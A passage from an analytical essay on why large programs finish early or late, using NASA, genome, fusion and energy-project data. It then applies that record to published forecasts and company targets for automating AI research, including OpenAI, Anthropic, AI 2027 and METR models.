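Solar power shows that plans can fully account for a fast improvement. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports that the price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent over a decade. That is a rate of r = 0.23, about twice that of a typical technology. Yet the 41 solar projects in the paper's data cost on average 1 percent more than budgeted. Developers can plan with current prices, so cheaper panels lower a solar farm's budget as well as its final cost.

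The genome project did better than its plan because sequencing capacity grew about twice as fast after 1998 as the deadline required. The AI system that proved Fermat's Last Theorem was not in Buzzard's plan. Both cases fit the claim that only improvement beyond the plan leads to an early finish. But such improvement is not enough, since the designers at Livermore also found methods outside their original plan and did not finish early. It is also not always necessary, because the Roman telescope's reserve could account for its early launch.

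The rule is also hard to use in advance. After any early finish, someone can point to a part of the work that went faster than planned, so the rule will seem to hold every time. A fair test needs a record, made before the outcome is known, of how much improvement the planners expected. The genome project had such a record because its sponsors published a target cost per base. But a forecaster who applied the rule in 1995 would have predicted a late finish, because costs were falling more slowly than planned.

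No such record exists for the vaccine. Fauci's forecast allowed less than half the time any earlier vaccine had taken, so he must have expected much faster work than usual, but nobody can say how far the actual speed exceeded his assumptions.

### Programs that depend on immature technology

A method that a program needs but does not yet have can delay the program. NASA uses nine technology readiness levels to rate how close a technology is to use. At level 4, a component has worked in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype has worked in conditions like those it will face, and at level 9 the technology has flown successfully. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compared the readiness of 28 NASA programs at the start with their later delays. Each program's readiness was the average level of its components, with more weight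 given to expensive ones, rounded down.

| Readiness level at the start | Average schedule growth |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

They summarized the trend with a curve:

average schedule growth = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × readiness level)

On this curve, each additional level cuts the expected schedule growth by about 43 percent. The curve fits closely, but it is based on only five averages, each covering about six programs. Individual programs varied much more, and at every level at least one finished almost exactly on time. Dubos and colleagues suspected that the programs that finished on time with immature technology had large reserves in their original schedules, but their data could not confirm this.

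They also calculated that a program at level 6 would need to add 43 percent to its schedule to have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, if delays followed a symmetrical bell curve. That figure is probably too low because the real distribution is not symmetrical. A few very long delays raise NASA's average schedule growth well above its median.

GAO checks technology for the same reason. Its earlier work found that projects that built in immature technology went on to cost more and take longer, partly because their designs were less likely to stay stable. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024) reported that nine of 11 projects with critical new technologies had brought those technologies to level 6 by the preliminary design review. The exceptions were the Roman telescope and the power module for the Gateway lunar station.

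Roman's last new technology reached level 6 in 2022, more than two years after its review, but the telescope still launched early. None of the Gateway module's nine technologies was ready at its review in November 2021, and NASA paused the whole station in 2026. Immature technology may not have caused the pause, since the reasons GAO lists include a change in NASA's plans for the Moon and hardware problems such as corrosion in a different module.

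Checking readiness at the design review may also make projects look more punctual than they are, because NASA's baselines leave out the time spent maturing a technology beforehand. A project that spends two more years preparing could meet its baseline without finishing any sooner.

The genome project seems to contradict the NASA results, because it began with sequencing technology far too slow for its goal and still finished early. The difference is probably that the genome laboratories could keep working while they waited for better technology. Their old machines read DNA slowly but reliably, so a failed replacement would have slowed the project without stopping it. A spacecraft usually cannot fly until its new technology works. The scientists at Livermore had no fallback either, because their original target did not ignite. A new method is therefore a reason to forecast a delay if the program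 cannot proceed without it.

### Repetition and divisible work

Facilities run late partly because they need many different parts at once. Interchangeable tasks carry less risk of delay. If three crews are assembling identical solar panels, a crew that finishes early can take over work from one that has fallen behind.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested whether projects made of repeated units perform better. They had comparable cost data on 11,011 projects of 23 types, and classified four types as fully modular: solar farms, wind farms, power transmission lines and pipelines. The 612 projects of these four types had an average cost overrun of 12 percent, compared with 54 percent for the rest. Costs exceeded the budget by more than 50 percent in 8 percent of the modular projects and 19 percent of the others.

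For the modular projects, the average overrun stabilizes as the sample grows. For the others, some overruns were so extreme that one more like them could shift the average substantially, however large the sample already was. Most large research programs are one of a kind, so an average from their reference class is less reliable than one would expect from its sample size.

The size of the gap is doubtful, however. No accepted measure of modularity exists, and the four project types classed as modular are the four with the lowest overruns. Pipelines, with an average overrun of 14 percent, were classed as modular, while roads, at 15 percent, were put in the comparison group. Splitting a ranked list this way produces a gap even if modularity has no effect. More than half of the comparison projects were also in information technology. Without them, the comparison group's average overrun falls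 from 54 percent to about 33 percent, still almost three times the modular figure.

The data also measure cost rather than time, and cost is an imperfect substitute for schedule. *Schedule Matters* (Majerowicz and Shinn, 2016) found that differences in schedule growth statistically accounted for 61 percent of the variation in cost growth across 20 NASA science missions.

A 2025 study by Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University directly measured delay in 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. Hurley reported for the university that the average project took almost two years longer than planned. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* gives average schedule growth of 64 percent for nuclear plants and 58.8 percent for geothermal plants, while solar farms finished close to their planned dates.

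The average delay was 35 months for nuclear plants, 27 for hydroelectric dams and 11 for geothermal plants, according to pv magazine. Solar farms and transmission lines typically finished early or with little delay, and those that were late averaged about one month. Geothermal delays were only a third as long as nuclear ones but nearly as large as a share of planned construction time, because geothermal plants had much shorter construction schedules.

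Sovacool and Ryu found that after 1976, experience reduced overruns in solar and wind power but not in nuclear power. Nuclear designs became more complex, and safety requirements grew faster than builders learned. This fits the claim that improvement brings early finishes only if the goal stays fixed. Nuclear builders have also had less chance to repeat their work. In Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg says that attempts to make nuclear plants modular have not yet succeeded and that builders still custom-build most of each plant on site.

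Project size could also explain the difference. The same study found that costs escalated much more in projects above 1,561 megawatts, and solar farms are usually far smaller than nuclear plants. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of repetition from that of size. Solar farms are also newer on average, and their builders face different regulators.

Repetition can make a program finish early without any change of method. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a program in Nepal that built 20,000 schools and classrooms and finished years ahead of schedule. Officials and villagers chose among three basic designs, depending on the slope of the site, and builders applied what they learned in one district to the next. Flyvbjerg considered donors' money, a supportive ministry and good management as explanations, but after years of studying other projects he decided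 that repetition and speed mattered most. He may be right, but one program cannot show this, and he is not a neutral judge because he helped plan the program.

Divisible work can also become useful long before it is finished. Tesla designed its battery factory in Nevada as 21 blocks, each able to operate while others were being built. It broke ground in late 2014 and was making home batteries there within about a year. By July 2016 it had completed three blocks, and in early 2021 Flyvbjerg still described the factory as under construction. The right forecast for the first batteries would have been years earlier than the right forecast for the whole building.

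Of the three claims, the one that requires divisible work and a fixed goal fits the table best. The genome project and the Fermat proof largely met both conditions and finished early. ITER's parts depend closely on one another, and nobody at Livermore could divide up the search for a working target in advance, so both projects ran late despite better methods. The vaccine fits less well because its developers could spread a trial across 44,000 volunteers but could not know beforehand whether it would work.

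The claim holds only if the new method also works on every unit that counts. The machines that read most of the human genome could not read the last 8 percent, even though the work was divisible and the goal was still to sequence every base.

Repetition seems to keep errors small, which is probably why solar farms finish close to their dates. To finish in half the planned time, a program probably also needs a gain in speed that its planners did not foresee. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it would have to be tested on cases other than the ones that suggested it.

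### Other explanations for the early finishes

Every early finish in the table has at least one explanation besides a better method. A statistical model could match every result exactly and still be wrong, because there are only five changes of method and at least as many other possible causes.

Money is the hardest of these causes to separate from technology, because a program with more money can buy better equipment and also hire more people. Steady funding may help by itself. According to Majerowicz and Shinn, NASA's inspector general in 2012 listed unstable funding as one of four main reasons for the agency's overruns, along with optimism, underestimated technical complexity and too few opportunities for project managers to gain experience. If well-funded programs adopt more new methods, those methods will seem to bring early finishes even when the money was the main cause.

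Rivalry also makes it hard to tell from the dates alone whether a better method saved the time. Competitors may push a program to adopt a new machine, but they may also push its managers to work longer hours, publish a draft first or narrow the goal.

Hindsight makes the successful method look more predictable than it was. Suppose a program has five possible new methods, each with an independent 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67 percent, so planners can reasonably expect some improvement, but any one method they name in advance will probably fail. The 1990 genome plan was in this position, since capillary machines were one of several candidates. A history that covers only the capillary machines omits the alternatives that looked equally promising.

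The same problem affects any search for a program's "key innovation." Historians look for one after a success but look for the main mistake after a failure, so late programs may have adopted equally good innovations that nobody wrote about. A fair comparison would have to search for new methods as carefully in late programs as in early ones.

### A dataset that would settle the question

To test the claims properly, researchers would have to select programs when sponsors approve the first dated plan, before anyone knows the outcome. For each program they would record the definition of finished, the budget and the schedule reserve. They would also record the rate of improvement that the planners expected, the share of the work that a better method could speed up, and whether the program could continue without a better method. They would then follow every program to its end, including those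 that sponsors cancel.

Even with these records, simply comparing programs that changed method with those that did not would be misleading, because longer programs have more time to adopt a new method. Suppose a program has a 10 percent chance each year of adopting a new method, and the method has no effect on how long the program takes. A program that lasts five years has a 41 percent chance of adopting one, and a program that lasts 15 years has a 79 percent chance. Programs with new methods would take longer on average, even though the methods did not slow them down. Researchers could avoid this bias by comparing each program, when it switches, with others that are equally far along and equally late but have not switched.

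A study would need a sample of many more than ten programs. If 20 percent of programs finish early with their original method and 40 percent do so with a better one, researchers would need about 80 programs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only 52 major NASA projects in GAO's annual reports have finished development since 2009, so researchers would have to combine records from several agencies and countries.

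Energy researchers have shown that samples of this size are possible. *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) covers 401 electricity projects, and Sovacool and Ryu had data on 662 energy projects by 2025. It is harder to find out what planners expected from future technology, because this can rarely be inferred from budgets and construction dates.

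Studying smaller projects would be quicker. Researchers could follow many laboratories sequencing individual genomes, or many teams formalizing individual theorems, and have results within a few years. When a new machine is in short supply, a funder could assign it by lottery among laboratories that have already filed dated plans. The laboratories that received the machine and those that didn't would then have about the same money, rivalry and reserve in their plans on average, so a difference in finishing times would be due to the machine. The results would apply less to programs like ITER, where one late component can hold up everything else.

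## Forecasts of automated AI research and their record so far

AI research is still under way, so it has no schedule ratio yet. But developers have published dates for automating it, and independent forecasters revise their own dates every few months. Both groups have predicted enough intermediate steps to show how large their errors have been so far.

### Targets, forecasts and milestones

A target is a date an organization works toward. A company can choose an early one to motivate its staff, as Musk does at SpaceX, and can change its spending or its definition of success to meet it. A forecast gives the probability of an event by some date, and most forecasts of automated AI research extend a measured trend. A confident forecast that turns out wrong is evidence against the forecaster's method, but a missed target is only weak evidence of what the company expected.

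The dates also refer to different events. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its later forecasts use several milestones, including the automated coder in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and two more advanced ones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes a milestone from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

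| Milestone | Used by | Definition | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | September 2026, declared met |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Advances AI research under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Powerful AI | Anthropic | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
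| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028, one author's median in spring 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures Project | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
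| 99 percent automation | METR | AI does 99 percent of the tasks in AI research and development | 2032 |

Only the superhuman AI researcher clearly means AI research done without human researchers. OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target even if people still chose every project.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set both of the company's deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal, "according to our measurements." OpenAI judged its own target without naming any test or pass mark. By that assessment, the schedule ratio is about 1.0.

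Some of the measurements cover researchers' use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at list prices, and the research staff got 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor. eWeek points out that the second figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers agents could replace.

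Success rates are a closer measure of what the goal describes. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success generally rose between January and July. But in the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and the definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows any amount of human direction. A goal this loose is easy to meet on time, whereas the genome project's sponsors had defined a finished sequence years in advance.

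Meeting the first target is only weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the second. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

### Anthropic's expectation for early 2027

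In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This is closer to a forecast than a target, though Anthropic controls some of the work that would make it come true. The company gave no probability, and its statements range from "we expect" to the much weaker "could."

Around November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He inferred from Anthropic's description that powerful AI would be able to do all or virtually all AI research and development, at least as fast as people do it now. The prediction will have failed if AI systems obviously cannot do this by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

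Greenblatt worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027, compressing the AI 2027 scenario to allow an earlier check. On that path, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times in June and about five times in September. By September AI systems would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months. They would take over research engineering by December and the rest of AI research by February 2027.

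The evidence from autumn 2026 is ahead of this path on one measure and far behind it on the other. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, more than twice the September figure. At OpenAI, agents working unaided failed most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The second measure deserves more weight because a completed task is easier to verify than a feeling of working faster, though the two companies may differ. Greenblatt himself expected that in early 2027 AI would usually succeed at tasks lasting a full workday and would make research engineering about twice as fast.

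### How the AI 2027 model reached a date

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by estimating how long skilled people need for it, and most of its tasks are in software. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025.

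The timelines model behind AI 2027 used this trend in one of its two methods. Its forecasters estimated the horizon that an AI system would need to replace a company's best programmers, counted the doublings needed to reach it, and multiplied by the time each would take. They shortened the result to allow for AI speeding up its own development. In the other method, they projected when AI would master a benchmark of research engineering tasks, then added time for each way real work is harder, such as larger codebases and less frequent feedback.

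Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks and needs to do tasks of about 1,000 hours, which is ten doublings away. If each doubling takes six months, this will take five years. But a model that can do month-long tasks may already have most of the skills needed for year-long ones, so later doublings may come faster. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the total falls to 3.3 years. If each takes 10 percent more, because long tasks are harder to train on, it rises to eight years. A few years of noisy data cannot easily distinguish these cases.

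The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025 with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. In each simulated year, human researchers, AI systems and computing power together produce better algorithms. These raise effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. More effective compute lets AI do more of the coding and improves its "research taste," or skill at choosing experiments, which speeds up the next year's progress. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

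The new model still depended heavily on how the doublings change. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the parameter that controls this could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Because this one parameter is so uncertain, the model's 32 other parameters cannot make the date reliable.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of anchoring the model, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If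 the doubling time were 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would arrive in late 2027. The uplift method is less sensitive to assumptions about distant doublings, but its inputs are mostly impressions of how much faster people are working.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR built the simpler model in February 2026, in about 15 hours, to see whether the conclusions survived with fewer assumptions. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use the time horizon. Its main quantity is f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. People do only the rest, so their labor L is spread over a share 1 − f of the tasks:

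research output = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

C is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power each contribute. Software efficiency S grows with research output, and the exponent β sets how much harder improvements become to find as S rises. If AI does 99 percent of the tasks, each person can put 100 times as much effort into each remaining task. This follows from Amdahl's law if AI does its tasks instantly. Critics of AI 2027 rely on the same law when they argue that the unautomated tasks would hold back the rest.

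The last part of the model calculates the share of tasks that are automated, f, from effective compute, C × S. The ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, f/(1 − f), is proportional to effective compute raised to the power v. The automated share therefore follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

A hand calculation roughly reproduces the date. Kwa assumed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026 and that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. With the middle values, 0.375 and 2.85, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold to raise the ratio f/(1 − f) from 0.6 to 99, its value when f is 99 percent. Software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, AI would reach 99 percent in 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. The full model gives a later median because growth in computing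 power slows after 2029. Kwa put the median in late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, a small difference given the uncertainty in the inputs.

The forecast depends most on β and v, and nobody has measured either well. Kwa found that the median stays before 2036 unless 1/v exceeds about 3.6 or both parameters are unfavorable. Kwa also made three deliberately cautious assumptions: automation never becomes complete, AI cannot substitute for people on unautomated tasks, and progress does not accelerate by itself, which the AI 2027 model allowed. If current growth continues, these fairly conservative assumptions imply a date of 2032.

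Nobody can test the model against earlier years, because AI did little AI research before 2025. Its parameter values came from other models and from asking people informally, so its agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence that it is right.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and many forecasters brought their dates forward in response. After interviewing staff and examining internal data, the investigators estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that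 would stop it from increasing.

The main public evidence for faster AI progress is Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. This version includes models Anthropic has not released. With released models alone, a single jump in spring 2026 fits the data almost as well as a lasting increase in the speed of progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration therefore depends on METR's judgment, which is stronger evidence than the company's own claim but is not a published measurement.

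If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half to two thirds of the growth, then doubling the total without adding computing power any faster requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

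Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumed that labor and experiments matter equally, so that progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of labor. Labor must then increase by the square of the speed-up. Widening the range of speed-ups to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty gives a factor of 4 to 9. After several months of faster progress, researchers will have used up the easiest ideas, which raises the factor to perhaps 10, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work every day.

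Cotra noted that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but two problems make the match less convincing. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. The calculation is also sensitive to its use of a square root. Kwa's model gave labor an exponent of at most 0.35, and with that value algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast only if labor increased about 14-fold. Either people's work matters more to progress than Kwa assumed, or something other than AI caused more of the acceleration than METR guessed.

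### Forecasts since the assessment

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down.

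They reached that date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, as does extending a chart of the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated. Extending the staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later.

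The filtered result is the least reliable of these. It comes from a small minority of runs, whose parameter combinations the authors had considered unlikely in August. They have not settled on why the original model was wrong. Every method also assumes that METR's estimate or Anthropic's data are about right. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

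Kokotajlo's central date has moved both ways since AI 2027 appeared.

| Date of forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The title of *AI 2027* confused many readers about the scenario's first forecast date for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself very quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but that his median had moved to 2028 before publication.

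The rows are only roughly comparable because the events are not identical, but the forecast date for the automated coder moved by more than a year in about three months. ITER's dates, by contrast, have only moved later. Revisions in both directions suggest that a forecaster has no constant bias. But when a date about two years away can move by a year within a few months, it is reasonable to treat the latest date as uncertain by at least a year.

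Other forecasters cover a wider range:

- **Zvi Mowshowitz,** who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). Mowshowitz would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.
- **Dwarkesh Patel,** a podcaster who had earlier expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, now expects it by 2030.
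- **Ajeya Cotra** calculated that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence could arrive within a year, but called this a naive extrapolation.

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Several of these forecasters comment on one another's drafts, and nearly all of them were reacting to the same assessment. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, most of the shorter forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

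### Success rates on research tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what agents can do without help. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up subtitled "The jagged frontier," measured agents' work inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

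The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The work is also expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computation a day.

These figures can be extended in the same way as Kwa's model, by assuming that the ratio of successes to failures keeps growing at a constant rate. Agents would then complete 90 percent of the tasks in both bands by early 2028, close to OpenAI's target date, and 99 percent in the first half of 2029. This projection is weak because each band has only two data points. The sample also consists of tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and their choices may change. If researchers delegate harder work as agents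 improve, the rates understate the improvement. The rates overstate how much of all research AI could do if researchers don't delegate tasks they expect agents to fail.

None of the tasks in these bands takes more than a day, and few involve deciding what to study. METR tried to cover that gap in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by adding much longer tasks and ones that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on some kinds of task. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

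A likely cause of the difference is that developers improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training reinforces the ones that succeed. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer in seconds. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, so such choices provide few examples to learn from. Models may still acquire judgment indirectly, and a failure on one design task does not show how far they are from having it.

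### Predictions that came too early

The best-known predictions about AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which gives a schedule ratio of 3.9. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Sixty-one years later they still cannot, so the ratio is already above 3.

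Such examples do not represent everything experts thought at the time, because spectacular failures are easier to remember, just as projects with scandalous overruns are more likely to be audited. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Few experts afterward predicted human-level AI within a few years, and later accounts often exaggerate how widespread the early optimism was.

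The early forecasters also had almost no measured trends to extrapolate. Like physicists at Livermore before the first ignition shots, they could not say how much work remained. Today's forecasters do have measured trends, so the old ratios are weak evidence about their dates. The old errors are more useful for showing what happens when a forecaster mistakes progress on one kind of task, such as proving simple theorems, for progress on all of them.

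Some recent predictions were also too early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt judged that this had not happened, though the answer depended on whose code one counted. Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, such as models reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. That month, Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

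AI 2027 contains checkable predictions for each period, so it is the closest thing this field has to a baseline. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured quantities were changing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75 percent. If those rates held throughout, the schedule ratio would be about 1.5 or 1.3. The forecasters graded their own work and had to choose how to combine very different measures, but they published a result that counted against them.

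### Predictions that came too late

In 2026, by contrast, forecasts mostly underestimated progress. On January 14, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours by early March. More than half of the doublings Cotra had expected in a year had apparently happened within two months.

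The trend that Greenblatt used to argue against Anthropic's prediction was also too slow. It implied a horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but the measured horizon had already reached three quarters of that about ten months earlier.

These misses are less certain than they appear, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the new model. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered no longer clearly measures how fast they are improving. METR's 95 percent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were consistent with almost no improvement or with far more than Cotra had forecast.

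Until autumn 2026, forecasters had tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate its practical effects. METR's assessment of Anthropic breaks that pattern, because a doubled pace of progress is a larger practical effect than nearly everyone had expected. Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress on this measure was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although progress had been behind the scenario on most others.

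### The developers who thought they were faster

A 2025 experiment by METR shows how far impressions of AI's help can differ from its actual effect. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. For each of 246 real tasks from their work, it decided at random whether they could use AI tools.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. The tasks took almost 1.6 times as long as they had expected, about the same ratio as for the psychology students' theses. The trial is weak evidence of how much current agents help, because the tools dated from early 2025 and the programmers knew their own code extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute. Its more lasting result is that skilled people could not tell from experience whether a tool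 was speeding them up or slowing them down.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that AI now appeared to make programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. The experiment's design had begun to fail, so METR (2026) presented the results as part of an effort to improve how it measures the acceleration of AI research. Programmers who expected the most from AI were reluctant to join a study that required them to do some tasks without it, and their absence probably made the measured gain too small.

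Random assignment may become even harder as agents improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. Forecasters will then have to rely more on companies' own records and on surveys, whose weakness the first trial showed. The 12-fold gain reported at Anthropic comes from people using far better tools than programmers had in 2025, but nobody has tested it against a comparison group.

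## Applying the historical record to automated AI research

The simplest way to apply the historical record is to treat a date for automated AI research as a plan and lengthen it by as much as past plans overran. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 suits this method because it has both a start date and a deadline. Altman announced the target on October 28, 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. If the deadline is the end of March, the plan lasts 29 months from the announcement.

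### A corrected date for OpenAI's target

Multiplying the 29 months by a schedule ratio from an earlier program gives a corrected duration, and therefore a corrected date.

| Source of the ratio | Schedule ratio | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, 1990 plan | 0.83 | November 2027 |
| 40 NASA missions | 1.22 | October 2028 |
| 25 NASA missions | 1.56 | August 2029 |
| Ignition at Livermore, 2000 plan | 2.1 | November 2030 |
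| Ignition at Livermore, 2008 plan | 3.5 | April 2034 |

The dates span nearly six and a half years solely because they are based on different ratios. The two NASA averages give dates ten months apart, and two plans for the same laser give dates more than three years apart.

The chance of meeting the target depends just as much on the reference class. About 10 percent of NASA missions, 20 percent of surgical trials and, by a looser standard, 78 percent of Department of Energy science projects finished on time.

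The estimated delay also depends on the start date, and OpenAI began this work before it announced the target. A post in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) from the week of the announcement describes the company's coding agent, Codex, managing 16 experiments at once. If the work started two years before the announcement, the plan would be 53 months long, and schedule growth of 22 percent would add 12 months instead of six.

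OpenAI's record gives no reason for a correction, but it consists of one easier goal that the company itself declared met. The time already spent is firmer evidence. By early December 2026, 13 of the 29 months had passed, so a schedule ratio below 0.45 was no longer possible.

### Why trend forecasts need a different correction

Schedule ratios measure the errors of people who made plans, and a company's target can contain the same honest optimism and deliberate understatement.

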